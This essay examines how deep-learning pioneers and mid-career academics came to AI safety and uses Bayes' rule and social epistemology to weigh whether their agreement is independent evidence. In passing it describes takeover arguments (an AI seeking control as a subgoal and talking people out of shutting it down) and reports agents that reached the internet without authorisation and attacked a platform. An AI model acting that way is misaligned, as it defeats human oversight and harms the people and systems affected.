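# How deep-learning pioneers and mid-career academics came to AI safety, and whether their agreement is independent evidence

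## Two routes by which academics came to AI safety

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The concern here is mainly catastrophic harm from advanced systems, up to existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the 2000s and early 2010s, most of the people who worried about this were outside university computer science. Since then a number of professors have taken up the subject, including some of the most cited scientists alive, and people who argue about AI in public now treat their arrival as evidence. It is less clear what their arrival is evidence of, and much depends on how each professor came to the subject. Five careers cover most of the range.

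The pioneers are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior researchers who founded deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which current AI systems rest. Hinton earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Bengio earned his at McGill University in 1991, is a professor at the Université de Montréal, and directs LawZero, a non-profit that works on ways to restrain rogue AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, dates both men's public turn toward AI safety to 2023, the year Hinton left Google. Hinton has not softened his view since. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

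The other three are mid-career academics, professors who trained during or after the rise of deep learning. Jacob Steinhardt finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2018, is an associate professor at Berkeley and runs Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. He had published on AI accidents by 2016, as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but his first public statement about catastrophe is harder to date. David Krueger finished his doctoral training in Montreal in 2021 and is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. It is also unclear when he first spoke publicly about extinction. In 2023 he initiated the one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI "a global priority", which Bengio signed. By September 2026 he was arguing that merely slowing AI development would not be enough, according to *Human extinction ‘just a matter of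 time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Sam Bowman finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016. He works on technical AI safety at the AI company Anthropic and is on long-term leave from New York University, according to his homepage. He was writing publicly about catastrophic risk by September 2022 at the latest.

### The networks

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Its early ideas and organisations had nothing to do with AI. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals launched GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers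 William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income.

The rationalist community worried about AI risk from the beginning. It grew up around the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it focuses on reasoning well in everyday life and in large decisions. In 2000, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.

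In a guide posted on 1 September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Sam Bowman described how effective altruists and rationalists came to share a concern about AI risk. He wrote it for people from mainstream AI research who were about to encounter several unfamiliar subcultures. Effective altruists look for problems where one more dollar or one more worker makes a large difference, which favours problems that few others work on, including global catastrophes. The movement's researchers and organisations therefore gave AI risk a lot of attention, and sympathisers with strong computer science skills drifted towards it. Bowman described a more deliberate effort among rationalists. The Center for Applied Rationality ran skill-building workshops that "pushed participants hard to work on AI risks", and a decent number of long-time safety researchers entered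 the field that way. The rationalists also influenced effective altruism in its early years, so some of that movement's interest in AI came indirectly from them.

A few academics did work on AI safety. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the community off as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what one feels towards someone recruiting for a religion.

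Funding and training programmes followed the concern. Effective altruism accounts for a small part of global health spending but, in Transformer's judgement, dominates AI safety. Its largest funder in the field, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between January 2024 and roughly that date, it put more than $205 million towards work on advanced AI, including grants to universities. It is also Transformer's main funder, though the outlet complains about insularity. Donors close to the movement also fund much of MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors and whose applications grew about twentyfold in three years. From here on, "the networks" means the two communities together with these funders and programmes.

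In his guide, Bowman named thirteen people as the core AI safety community at the time, including Steinhardt and Krueger. Hinton and Bengio do not appear anywhere, and Bowman left himself off the list. He warned that the list was subjective and contentious, and that the whole guide reflected what he happened to have seen. He considered Steinhardt and Krueger part of AI safety, but he did not include them in his separate list for effective altruism or say how either man came to the field.

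### The usual contrast

The common account describes two routes by which people who hold university research posts came to AI safety. In this account, the pioneers came late from outside the field, after decades of building neural networks. They had nothing to gain from raising the alarm, and changed their minds when they saw what the machines could do. The younger professors met the arguments as students in effective altruist or rationalist circles and chose their careers accordingly.

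Bowman is the clearest exception to this account, though parts of it may well be right. In 2022 he described a more limited contact with effective altruism, through charitable giving, and nothing known so far places it in his student years. His homepage still recommends Giving What We Can, which fits someone drawn to effective altruism by giving but doesn't show how he came to AI safety.

The two groups also overlap in ways the story leaves out. Krueger learned deep learning in Montreal between 2013 and 2021, partly under Bengio, and now belongs to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The website of LawZero, Bengio's organisation, has a page titled *Jacob Steinhardt*. Paul Christiano, the first name on Bowman's list of the core community, made the case for slowing AI down in late 2026 in a series called the Hinton Lectures. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers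 finally sounds the alarm*, republished the lectures through 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. Overlap in 2026 does not show that anyone influenced anyone before 2023, but it does mean that, for either group, people's current associations are a poor guide to how they came to AI safety.

Two of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning are alarmed about AI, but the third, Yann LeCun, is not worried. Alexander mentions him in a parenthesis, along with the value of his company. A reader who only hears the two who are alarmed is seeing the result of selection, in which people who already share a concern are the ones recruited, promoted or quoted.

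### Two claims that rest on the same people

People cite academics' move into AI safety as evidence that the concern is warranted, because experts reached it themselves. They also cite it as evidence that the field no longer depends on effective altruism.

Alexander points to academics' independence from AI companies to rebut the theory that the companies talk up extinction to lift their share prices or capture their regulators. He cites Hinton, Bengio and a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a fairly strong reply to the corporate theory, though his remark that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company seems at odds with his own statement that Hinton had just resigned from one. But researchers without company ties may still have been influenced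 by the networks, and he offers no evidence on where the surveyed academics or the two pioneers first met the idea. Bowman's guide names Alexander's own blog as one of the influential institutions of the rationalist community. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but someone who suspects the networks of having spread the concern will want evidence from a source outside them.

Whether AI safety depends on effective altruism has become a political question in the United States. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, went further in an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, arguing that effective altruism is the ideological force behind AI safety and that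 its followers want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. If professors with no tie to the movement hold the same view of the risk, Sankar's account is at least incomplete.

Some of the movement's friends agree with him about the history, though. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference, who said that without "those pioneers", meaning effective altruists rather than Hinton and Bengio, nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Even if Brandes is right, the field may no longer need the movement's money and recruits. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only AI safety people. Counting people by label would make the field look as if it were separating from the movement, even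 though the same people are doing the same jobs.

The same biography can be weak evidence for one of the two conclusions and better evidence for the other. A professor might, for example, have accepted the argument in a student effective altruist group and now run a university laboratory on government grants. His agreement adds little to the case that the concern is warranted, because the movement supplied the argument and the students who found it unconvincing did something else. But his laboratory is decent evidence that the work can continue without the movement's money.

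Hinton is closer to the reverse. If he reached his view from his own knowledge of neural networks, his agreement is some evidence about the risk, but as a retired professor who gives interviews, he doesn't change who pays for research. Bengio may matter in both ways. According to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*, Canada and Germany have committed CAN$300 million (about US$214 million) to support his safety work, slightly more than the Coefficient Giving total above. That money may not have been spent yet, and government funding in 2026 doesn't show what Bengio had heard before 2023.

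Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should be central to ethical decisions, and critics often treat worry about AI as a consequence of it. In his guide, Bowman described the connection as shallow because, on the usual assumptions about the risk, an AI catastrophe would harm a huge number of people alive now, so it matters under almost any reasonable ethics. If he is right, a professor can accept the networks' argument about AI without adopting their moral philosophy.

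### What to ask of each case

The two routes differ mainly in what the person had heard about AI risk and from whom, what changed their mind, and whether their concern or their academic standing came first.

Exposure means having heard the arguments, and persuasion means coming to accept them. Persuasion may happen much later, for a reason unrelated to the original source. For example, a researcher might dismiss an argument in 2014 and accept it in 2023 because he saw a language model do something he had thought was decades away. If a trusted colleague persuaded him instead, his agreement partly duplicates the colleague's. The distinction matters in Bengio's case because Krueger's years in Montreal gave Bengio an opportunity to hear the arguments, though only the record can show whether he did.

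Critics usually cite whether a person's concern about AI came before their standing in the field, but they disagree about what the order means. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said that the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replied that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before he took the job, so the press was wrong to present him as a programmer alarmed by his own work. Alexander, by contrast, takes the early concern of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as a sign that Amodei means what he says. He cites a transcript from October 2013, years before there was any company to promote, in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky.

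If a professor was worried about AI before their career began, that is good evidence that the worry is sincere. It also raises the chance that the worry is why they entered the field, in which case their expertise did not produce it, so it is poor evidence of independent discovery. Their expertise could still have tested the worry. Ten years of research is plenty of time to find out that one was wrong, and a professor deserves more credit if they would have said so.

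Nearly all the evidence on these questions is people's own testimony, given after the fact. A scientist who explains in 2023 or 2026 why he changed his mind is reconstructing a process he may not have noticed at the time, and interviewers prefer a single moment of revelation to a slow drift. Official biographies are no more reliable. The one on LawZero's site credits Steinhardt with writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but doesn't mention his co-authors, who included Amodei and Christiano. That omission matters here because co-authorship is evidence of who was talking to whom.

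People now also have a reason to play down past ties to effective altruism. Amodei says that he is not part of the movement, though Khaleej Times describes him as a key figure of its early days, and a White House memo has accused it of preferring shrimp to families. A professor asked today about student friendships from 2011 has some incentive to remember them as casual. Older documents are less affected by this incentive. Bowman wrote his guide two months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and he listed its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, among the influential people of effective altruism, with no criticism harsher than a remark about odd optics.

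## When one expert's agreement counts as separate evidence

How strongly a professor's agreement supports a claim depends on how likely the professor would have been to agree if the claim were false. An outsider learns nothing from the agreement of someone who would have agreed either way, however distinguished that person is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, measures how strong the evidence is. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

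With two experts, call the claim H and the two agreements E1 and E2. Then:

odds after both = prior odds × P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | E1, H) / P(E2 | E1, not H)

The vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the probability that the second expert agrees if H is true, divided by the probability that he agrees if H is false, both given that the first expert agreed. It equals the second expert's own likelihood ratio only if the two experts judge independently given whether H is true.

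Experts can meet that condition and still agree often. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of two students who each answer five in six yes-or-no questions correctly. They must agree at least two-thirds of the time because both are usually right. The condition requires only that, once we know whether H is true, learning the first expert's opinion doesn't help us predict the second's.

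### Two experts and a 10% prior

Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each expert has a 60% chance of agreeing with it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented for illustration. One expert's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. A second, independent agreement moves the odds to 9:9, or 50%.

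Suppose the second expert copies the first half the time and thinks for himself otherwise. Once the first has agreed, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4/3, instead of 3 when he always thinks for himself, and the two agreements together give about 31%. Copying half the time removes about three-quarters of the second opinion's effect, because it makes him three times as likely to agree when the claim is false, which is when his disagreement would have been a useful warning. If he always copied, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 25%.

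Having more experts agree partly makes up for this. If nine more experts each copy the first expert half the time and otherwise judge alone, and all nine agree with him, the probability reaches about 82%. If all ten had judged independently, it would be above 99.9%.

### Twenty asked, one quoted

Even if experts form their views without copying one another, selection affects which of them the public hears about. Suppose a journalist asks twenty experts of this kind about a claim and reports only that one of them agreed. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one in twenty agrees is 1 − 0.4²⁰, or practically certain. If it is false, the chance is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a starting probability of 10% rises to only 10.1%. The expert may be sincere and brilliant and may have worked everything out alone, but the journalist would almost certainly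 have found someone who agreed even if the claim were false.

The full count is much more informative. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 3, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half.

| What the reader learns about the twenty | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agreed | 1.01 | 10.1% |
| 12 agreed | about 2,000 | 99.6% |
| 8 agreed | 1.6 | 15% |
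| 7 agreed | 0.27 | 3% |
| 4 agreed | about 0.001 | 0.01% |

On these numbers, agreement from only seven of the twenty experts is evidence against the claim, even though seven are enough to fill a conference panel. This assumes that the twenty judge separately. If they have been reading one another's work, or the same book, the ratios of 2,000 and 0.001 are both far too extreme.

Leaving out a dissenter, as people do when they cite Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With the invented numbers, two independent agreements give 50%, and adding one disagreement lowers that to 33%.

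Selection can also happen when people enter a field, long before a journalist calls any of them. If a field recruits only people who already accept its premise, its members will agree with the premise whether or not it is true, so asking more of them doesn't help. An outsider would need to know about the people who considered the field and stayed out, but they seldom publish their reasons.

### Followers who could have said no

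In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. He was doubtful that counting the experts on each side helps. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Given that the guru believes H, a follower believes it with probability 1 whether or not it is true. The last fraction in the formula is therefore 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as accurate as the guru.

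Goldman showed that the same holds for much less slavish followers. Someone might agree with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, but if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, his agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett gives the example of a student who rolls a die in a logic exam, writes the opposite of his neighbour's answer on a six, and copies it on any other roll. He will usually be right if his neighbour is good at logic, but someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns nothing more from his.

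On Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence if he was more likely to agree when H is true than when H is false. This can happen because he reached his view separately, for example through his own experiment. It can also happen when he got the idea and the reasons for it from the first expert, then thought of objections the first had never considered and found that they failed. Goldman thought it often reasonable to presume some such independence among scientists, who are supposed to criticise one another. But he did not think a majority alone could settle a dispute, since a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. He wrote that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, that would not incline him to think a layperson should side with the creationists.

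Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepted that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejected the general principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, describe his example of a weather forecaster whose predictions other people repeat. Those people may be bad at meteorology but still be good judges of meteorologists, because they know the forecaster's record. If so, their willingness to repeat the forecast is a reason to trust it. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, found the point persuasive for climate science, because even if most climate scientists had relied on a few colleagues for the conclusion that humans cause global warming, they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

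Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. As Barnett reports her view, a follower can rely entirely on a source and still do so autonomously if he assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what he already believes. His agreement then adds support. Lackey agreed that a blind follower's agreement adds none, but she thought this was because he is irrational and therefore not the first expert's equal.

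Barnett replied that a second person's agreement adds no evidence if an outsider who knew the first person's opinion could have been certain that the second would agree. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answer after considering whether she is good at logic. If he might have decided that she wasn't, an outsider learns from the copying that he approved of her, which supports her answer. If the outsider already knows that he approved of her, the approval is the evidence and the copying adds nothing, so Beth's answer would be just as credible if Chad fell ill and missed the exam.

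This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. People who would stop following a forecaster with a poor record are more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one, so they don't meet Goldman's formal definition of non-discriminating reflectors. Coady and Lackey have a good case that few real followers are as passive as the guru's followers in Goldman's example, but this doesn't refute his formula.

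The follower's skill at finding mistakes matters a great deal. Suppose that in the invented example the second expert gets the whole argument from the first, never rejects it if the claim is true, and finds the flaw half the time if the claim is false. The last fraction is then 1/0.5, or 2, and the two agreements make the claim 40% likely. If he finds the flaw only one time in ten, the figure is 27%, barely more than with the first expert alone. If he finds it four times in five, the figure is about 63%, which is higher than with two experts who never spoke to each other. So a professor who took the argument for AI risk straight from LessWrong could in principle be better evidence than one who thought of it himself, provided he was good at finding its flaws and would have reported them publicly.

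### Strangers with the same evidence

People who have never influenced each other can still fail to be independent witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists assuming otherwise as a mistake, because such people can share evidence, concepts and methods, and anything that affects several opinions at once will make them correlate.

The issue comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) examines when voters are independent. In one of its examples, sunny weather makes each juror in a trial a little more inclined to acquit. Someone who knows whether the defendant is guilty, but not what the weather is, can still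 treat one juror's vote to acquit as evidence of sunshine, and therefore as evidence that the next juror will acquit, although the jurors haven't spoken to each other.

Misleading evidence is a more serious common cause than weather. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, doctors must decide whether a woman is pregnant, and the test gives a rare false negative. Adding doctors doesn't help, because they are all looking at the same test. Dietrich and Spiekermann call a problem "easy" if the shared circumstances make each person more likely to be right, and "hard" if they make each person more likely to be wrong. They prove a revised theorem for the case where people are as likely to be right on easy problems as they are to be wrong on hard ones. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the proportion of easy problems.

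This limit can be severe. Suppose the shared evidence misleads people one time in ten, whether the claim is true or false. The majority verdict of a very large crowd is then right nine times in ten, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The two independent experts in the invented example also had a combined ratio of 9. Agreement among a million people with the same evidence would therefore raise the reader's probability from 10% to 50%, as those two experts did, and another million would not raise it further. Partial copying has no such limit, because some of the copiers still judge independently.

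Barnett reaches the same conclusion with an example about chickens. One person tells the sex of a chick from its head movements, and millions of others tell it from the way it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the one person says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should consider both answers about equally likely. The millions count as one opinion even if they discovered their method separately on different continents.

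AI researchers share much of the same evidence. They learn the same methods, read many of the same papers and try the same few leading models. Two professors who have never heard of effective altruism might both become alarmed because the same chatbot surprised them in the same month. Their agreement would not come from the networks' influence, but it would still be much weaker evidence than two separate discoveries, because both would be wrong if the chatbot were less impressive than it looked. Researchers who dismiss the risk also share a training, and if that training has a blind spot, a large number of dismissals may count as only a few independent judgments.

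Dietrich and Spiekermann expect easy problems to outnumber hard ones because people who were wrong more often than right would notice their failures and could improve by reversing their opinions. This reasoning works for doctors and weather forecasters, but it offers little reassurance about human extinction, where nobody has a record of past successes and failures to learn from.

### Hearing, trusting and checking

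Where a professor first heard about AI risk matters less to the value of his agreement than people on both sides tend to assume. People first hear most ideas from someone else. If he met the argument at an effective altruist dinner in 2012 and then judged it on his own knowledge, the last fraction in the formula may be close to what it would be if he had thought of the argument himself. The dinner does affect who has an opinion, since colleagues who were never invited may have formed no view, and their silence doesn't mean they rejected the argument.

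If instead he accepted the argument because the people at the dinner were clever and seemed sure of it, his agreement mostly repeats theirs. Coady and Lackey would add that his trust is itself a judgement about how well those people reason. That is fair, but it is one judgement about people and doesn't draw on his knowledge of neural networks. He may still be very accurate. Barnett describes a student who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She could easily be the most accurate of the four, but her answer is useless to anyone who has already heard the other three. A professor who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe because his colleagues give roughly that figure is in the same position.

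An expert's agreement is stronger evidence if he checked the argument before accepting it, but how much stronger depends on whether the check could have shown the argument to be wrong. A specialist in deep learning can test a claim about how training shapes a network's behaviour. He has less to go on with a claim about what a system much cleverer than any human would do, and may be able to ask only whether it sounds plausible. In discussing rumours, Alexandra cites research, going back to the 1940s, which found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. He attributes this to conditions that often hold at work: the listeners have a stake in the truth, several people are in a position to know the facts, and everyone knows whose word is unreliable. But he warns that in a group that shares false beliefs, a false rumour can seem plausible to each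 person who hears it. Members of the networks care whether they are right about AI, and many of them know one another well, but none has seen a superintelligent system, so none is in a position to know whether the central claim is true.

A professor's biography can contain some evidence that he checked the argument himself, such as years of rejecting it before accepting it, or published objections to part of the networks' case. Either would suggest that he was able to disagree. A professor whose views have always matched his friends' may have checked just as carefully, but outsiders can't tell.

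### The genetic fallacy

People who trace worry about AI back to effective altruism are likely to be accused of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The accusation is correct if they dismiss the worry outright. Sankar, the Palantir executive, could be entirely right about the movement's part in the history, and AI could still be dangerous. One argument for the danger is that a capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction. Its premises are true or false regardless of who paid for the workshop where someone first explained them.

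In the formula, a completely dependent opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability unchanged. In the invented example, a reader who learns that the second expert always copies the first goes back from 50% to 25%, the probability based on the first expert alone. Going below 25% would require evidence against the claim, such as several well-informed people having examined it and rejected it.

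But the objection doesn't justify simply counting experts. A person who cites five professors is asking the audience to rely on the professors' judgement without going through the argument, so it matters how the professors reached that judgement. Goldman has a good example, though he uses it to make a more general point about testimony. A man sits in his parked car with his eyes closed and listens to someone nearby calling out the make and colour of passing cars. He believes what he hears, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The cars may be exactly as described, but he has lost his reason for thinking so, and it would be strange to accuse him of a fallacy for no longer believing the speaker.

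In debates about AI, people often switch, without noticing, between citing experts' agreement and defending their arguments. Someone says that the leading scientists are worried, a critic replies that many of them got the worry from the same source, and the first person says that the critic should address the arguments. The critic should, but that doesn't make the scientists' agreement any stronger as evidence. Critics make a similar mistake when they show that some professors did not reach their views independently and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

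## Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton had heard the case for AI risk from one of its best-known advocates at least eight years before he took it up in public. In 2015 he gave the keynote at a Royal Society conference in London where Nick Bostrom also spoke. Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a very capable AI might gather resources and stop people from switching it off, even if its final goal was harmless. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. A New Yorker reporter profiling Bostrom came across the two men talking as the conference wound down (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015).

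Hinton said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He may have been alluding to Bostrom's complaint earlier that day that people make no effort to solve the problem of controlling AI, because they consider it either hopeless or so easy that it will solve itself. But when Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

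The reporter then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because biology has wired her to respond, but there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

By 2015, Hinton knew the argument and accepted a premise that many of his colleagues still reject, that people would struggle to control a machine smarter than they are. He carried on with his work because he enjoyed it and thought such machines were more than half a century away. As the common account says, seeing what AI could do changed his mind in 2023 about how soon such machines would arrive, but by then his doubts about control were at least eight years old.

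### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton told Toronto Life, for its article *Rage Against the Machine*, published in December 2023, that his change of mind began when he was trying to reduce the energy AI uses. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, while ChatGPT, by one estimate the magazine cites, used a gigawatt-hour a day, enough for more than 30,000 homes.

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Most systems learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that repeatedly passes data through the network and adjusts those strengths to reduce its errors. Hinton tried to build a network that worked more like a brain. It used less power, but it performed worse and was slow to pass on what it had learned.

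Ordinary digital systems don't have that last problem. A company can run a thousand exact copies of a network, give each copy different books to read, and then combine the changes to their connection strengths, so that every copy benefits from what all thousand read. This works because each connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. People have to put what they know into words, and their listeners have to work out what to change in their own brains.

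Hinton made the same point less gently at a conference in Las Vegas, where the futurist Ray Kurzweil had spoken before him. He said that an engineer can move a digital model to a new computer, but everything Kurzweil knows will disappear when Kurzweil dies.

Hinton has also compared the number of connections in the brain and in language models. The brain has something like 100 trillion, and the large language models of 2023 had perhaps a trillion at most, yet the models seemed to hold far more general knowledge than any one person. He took this as a sign that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's. This argument is weaker than the one about copies. It suggests that the models store facts compactly, but they were also trained on far more text than any person could read, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of it.

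For about fifty years Hinton had assumed that the brain would stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he told Toronto Life. The new factors seem to have been the failure of his low-power alternative and the performance of the latest chatbots. Engineers had already been training networks on many machines at once for years, as he well knew. He gave ChatGPT jokes and it explained why they were funny. It also solved brain teasers, which he called "way more reasoning than we thought these things could do a few years ago". He now thought AI might overtake people in five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Even the later date is 27 years earlier than the one he gave Bostrom.

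Other alarmed professors had seen the same chatbots as Hinton, but few had been trying, as he had, to make a brain-like alternative work. If his judgement adds anything to theirs, it probably comes from that attempt.

### From cleverer to dangerous

Machines that learn faster than people would not necessarily be a threat. Hinton also argued that people would give AI systems goals and let them make decisions without asking permission, because that is more efficient. He thought the systems would then set their own subgoals, as soldiers do when a general orders an attack without telling them where to point their guns. "A natural subgoal for any goal is to get more control," he said, because control helps with almost everything. He also expected that a superintelligent system could talk people out of switching it off.

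This argument is very close to Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*. Hinton could have worked it out for himself, since the reasoning is short and his 2015 remark about parents and children points the same way. He could equally have picked it up from Bostrom or from someone who had read him. Hinton's research on neural networks supports his claim about how fast machines can learn, so his view on that point is probably independent. His research has much less bearing on whether machines would seek control, so his agreement with the AI safety networks on that point may come partly from their influence.

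People who know the technology just as well have rejected this step. Yann LeCun said AI systems will have no destructive drives unless people build them in, and he sees no reason anyone would. Nick Frosst, who was Hinton's first employee at Google Brain's Toronto office and later co-founded the AI company Cohere, thought that language models merely predict the next word and "don't have the potential to go rogue". Hinton answered that calling a model a collection of scavenged text is like calling a person a collection of the animals they have eaten. This is a decent reply on whether models understand anything, but it doesn't show that they would want power.

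Frosst's claim looks less plausible in 2026 than it did then. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) reached the internet without authorisation, and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This shows that systems built on language models can take serious unauthorised actions, but it is less clear that these agents did so for the reason Hinton gave.

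### Leaving Google

Hinton announced his departure from Google on the front page of the New York Times on 2 May 2023. He had worked there since 2013, when the company bought his start-up, and had become a vice-president. According to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. That spring a woman wrote to him that her 17-year-old daughter had not slept for four days after reading his warnings. He replied, "I think it would be irresponsible not to speak out, given what I believe."

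It is hard to find anyone who persuaded him. Toronto Life names one person who encouraged him to go public, Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor who was also working for Anthropic by the end of 2023. But Hinton already had concerns when Grosse urged him to speak up, and the magazine does not attribute them to Grosse or to any book or essay. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever was then leading a safety team at OpenAI, and his Toronto colleague David Duvenaud had specialised in AI safety since about 2021. Either man could have discussed the subject with him before 2023, but the magazine does not report that they did. People close to Hinton did not always agree with him, and Frosst was one who disagreed.

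### Testimony against his own work

Many people find Hinton more credible because he is warning about the technology he spent his career developing. Courts similarly admit some statements that damage the speaker's own interests, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who also advises Google DeepMind, told Toronto Life that people took notice because they rarely see someone change sides. Aaron Brindle, who handled Hinton's press at Google, warned him that speaking out might overshadow everything else he had achieved.

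Hinton had less to lose than it might seem, though. He was 75, about to retire, and said that he didn't care about his legacy: "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it." He also gained a lot of attention, including more than a thousand interview requests and a dinner with Canada's prime minister. And his view is somewhat flattering to his work. If neural networks could end humanity, the man who did most to develop them has made one of the most important inventions in history, rather than just a useful tool for businesses, as Frosst's view implies.

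None of this gives much reason to doubt that Hinton means what he says, but he could still be mistaken. The argument from interest supports his being right only if a scientist with a motive to reject a conclusion demands stronger evidence before accepting it. That is plausible for most people but less so for Hinton. He had already told Bostrom that he expected AI to do harm and was building it anyway, so he seems not to have needed to believe his work was safe in order to continue it.

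Sceptics can also object that being good at building neural networks does not make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. Hinton's own record supports them. His forecasts of "no sooner than 2070" and "five to 20 years" cannot both be right, and he was already among the world's leading experts when he gave the first. Other researchers did no better. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that machines would take over nearly every area of intellect within a generation. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio, also of MIT, said that a machine able to describe pictures was at least twenty years away, and a month later Google announced one that wrote captions.

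This objection applies equally to LeCun's reassurances. It doesn't affect the argument about copies, which concerns how networks learn, Hinton's own subject. It does apply to his dates and to his odds of extinction, which he has put at 10% to 20%. Hinton doesn't claim much certainty about either. Toronto Life asked him whom an ordinary person should believe when he and Bengio disagree with LeCun, and he joked that he would go with the supermajority. But a two-to-one majority is weak evidence, even if the three men formed their judgments separately.

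### Warnings in company

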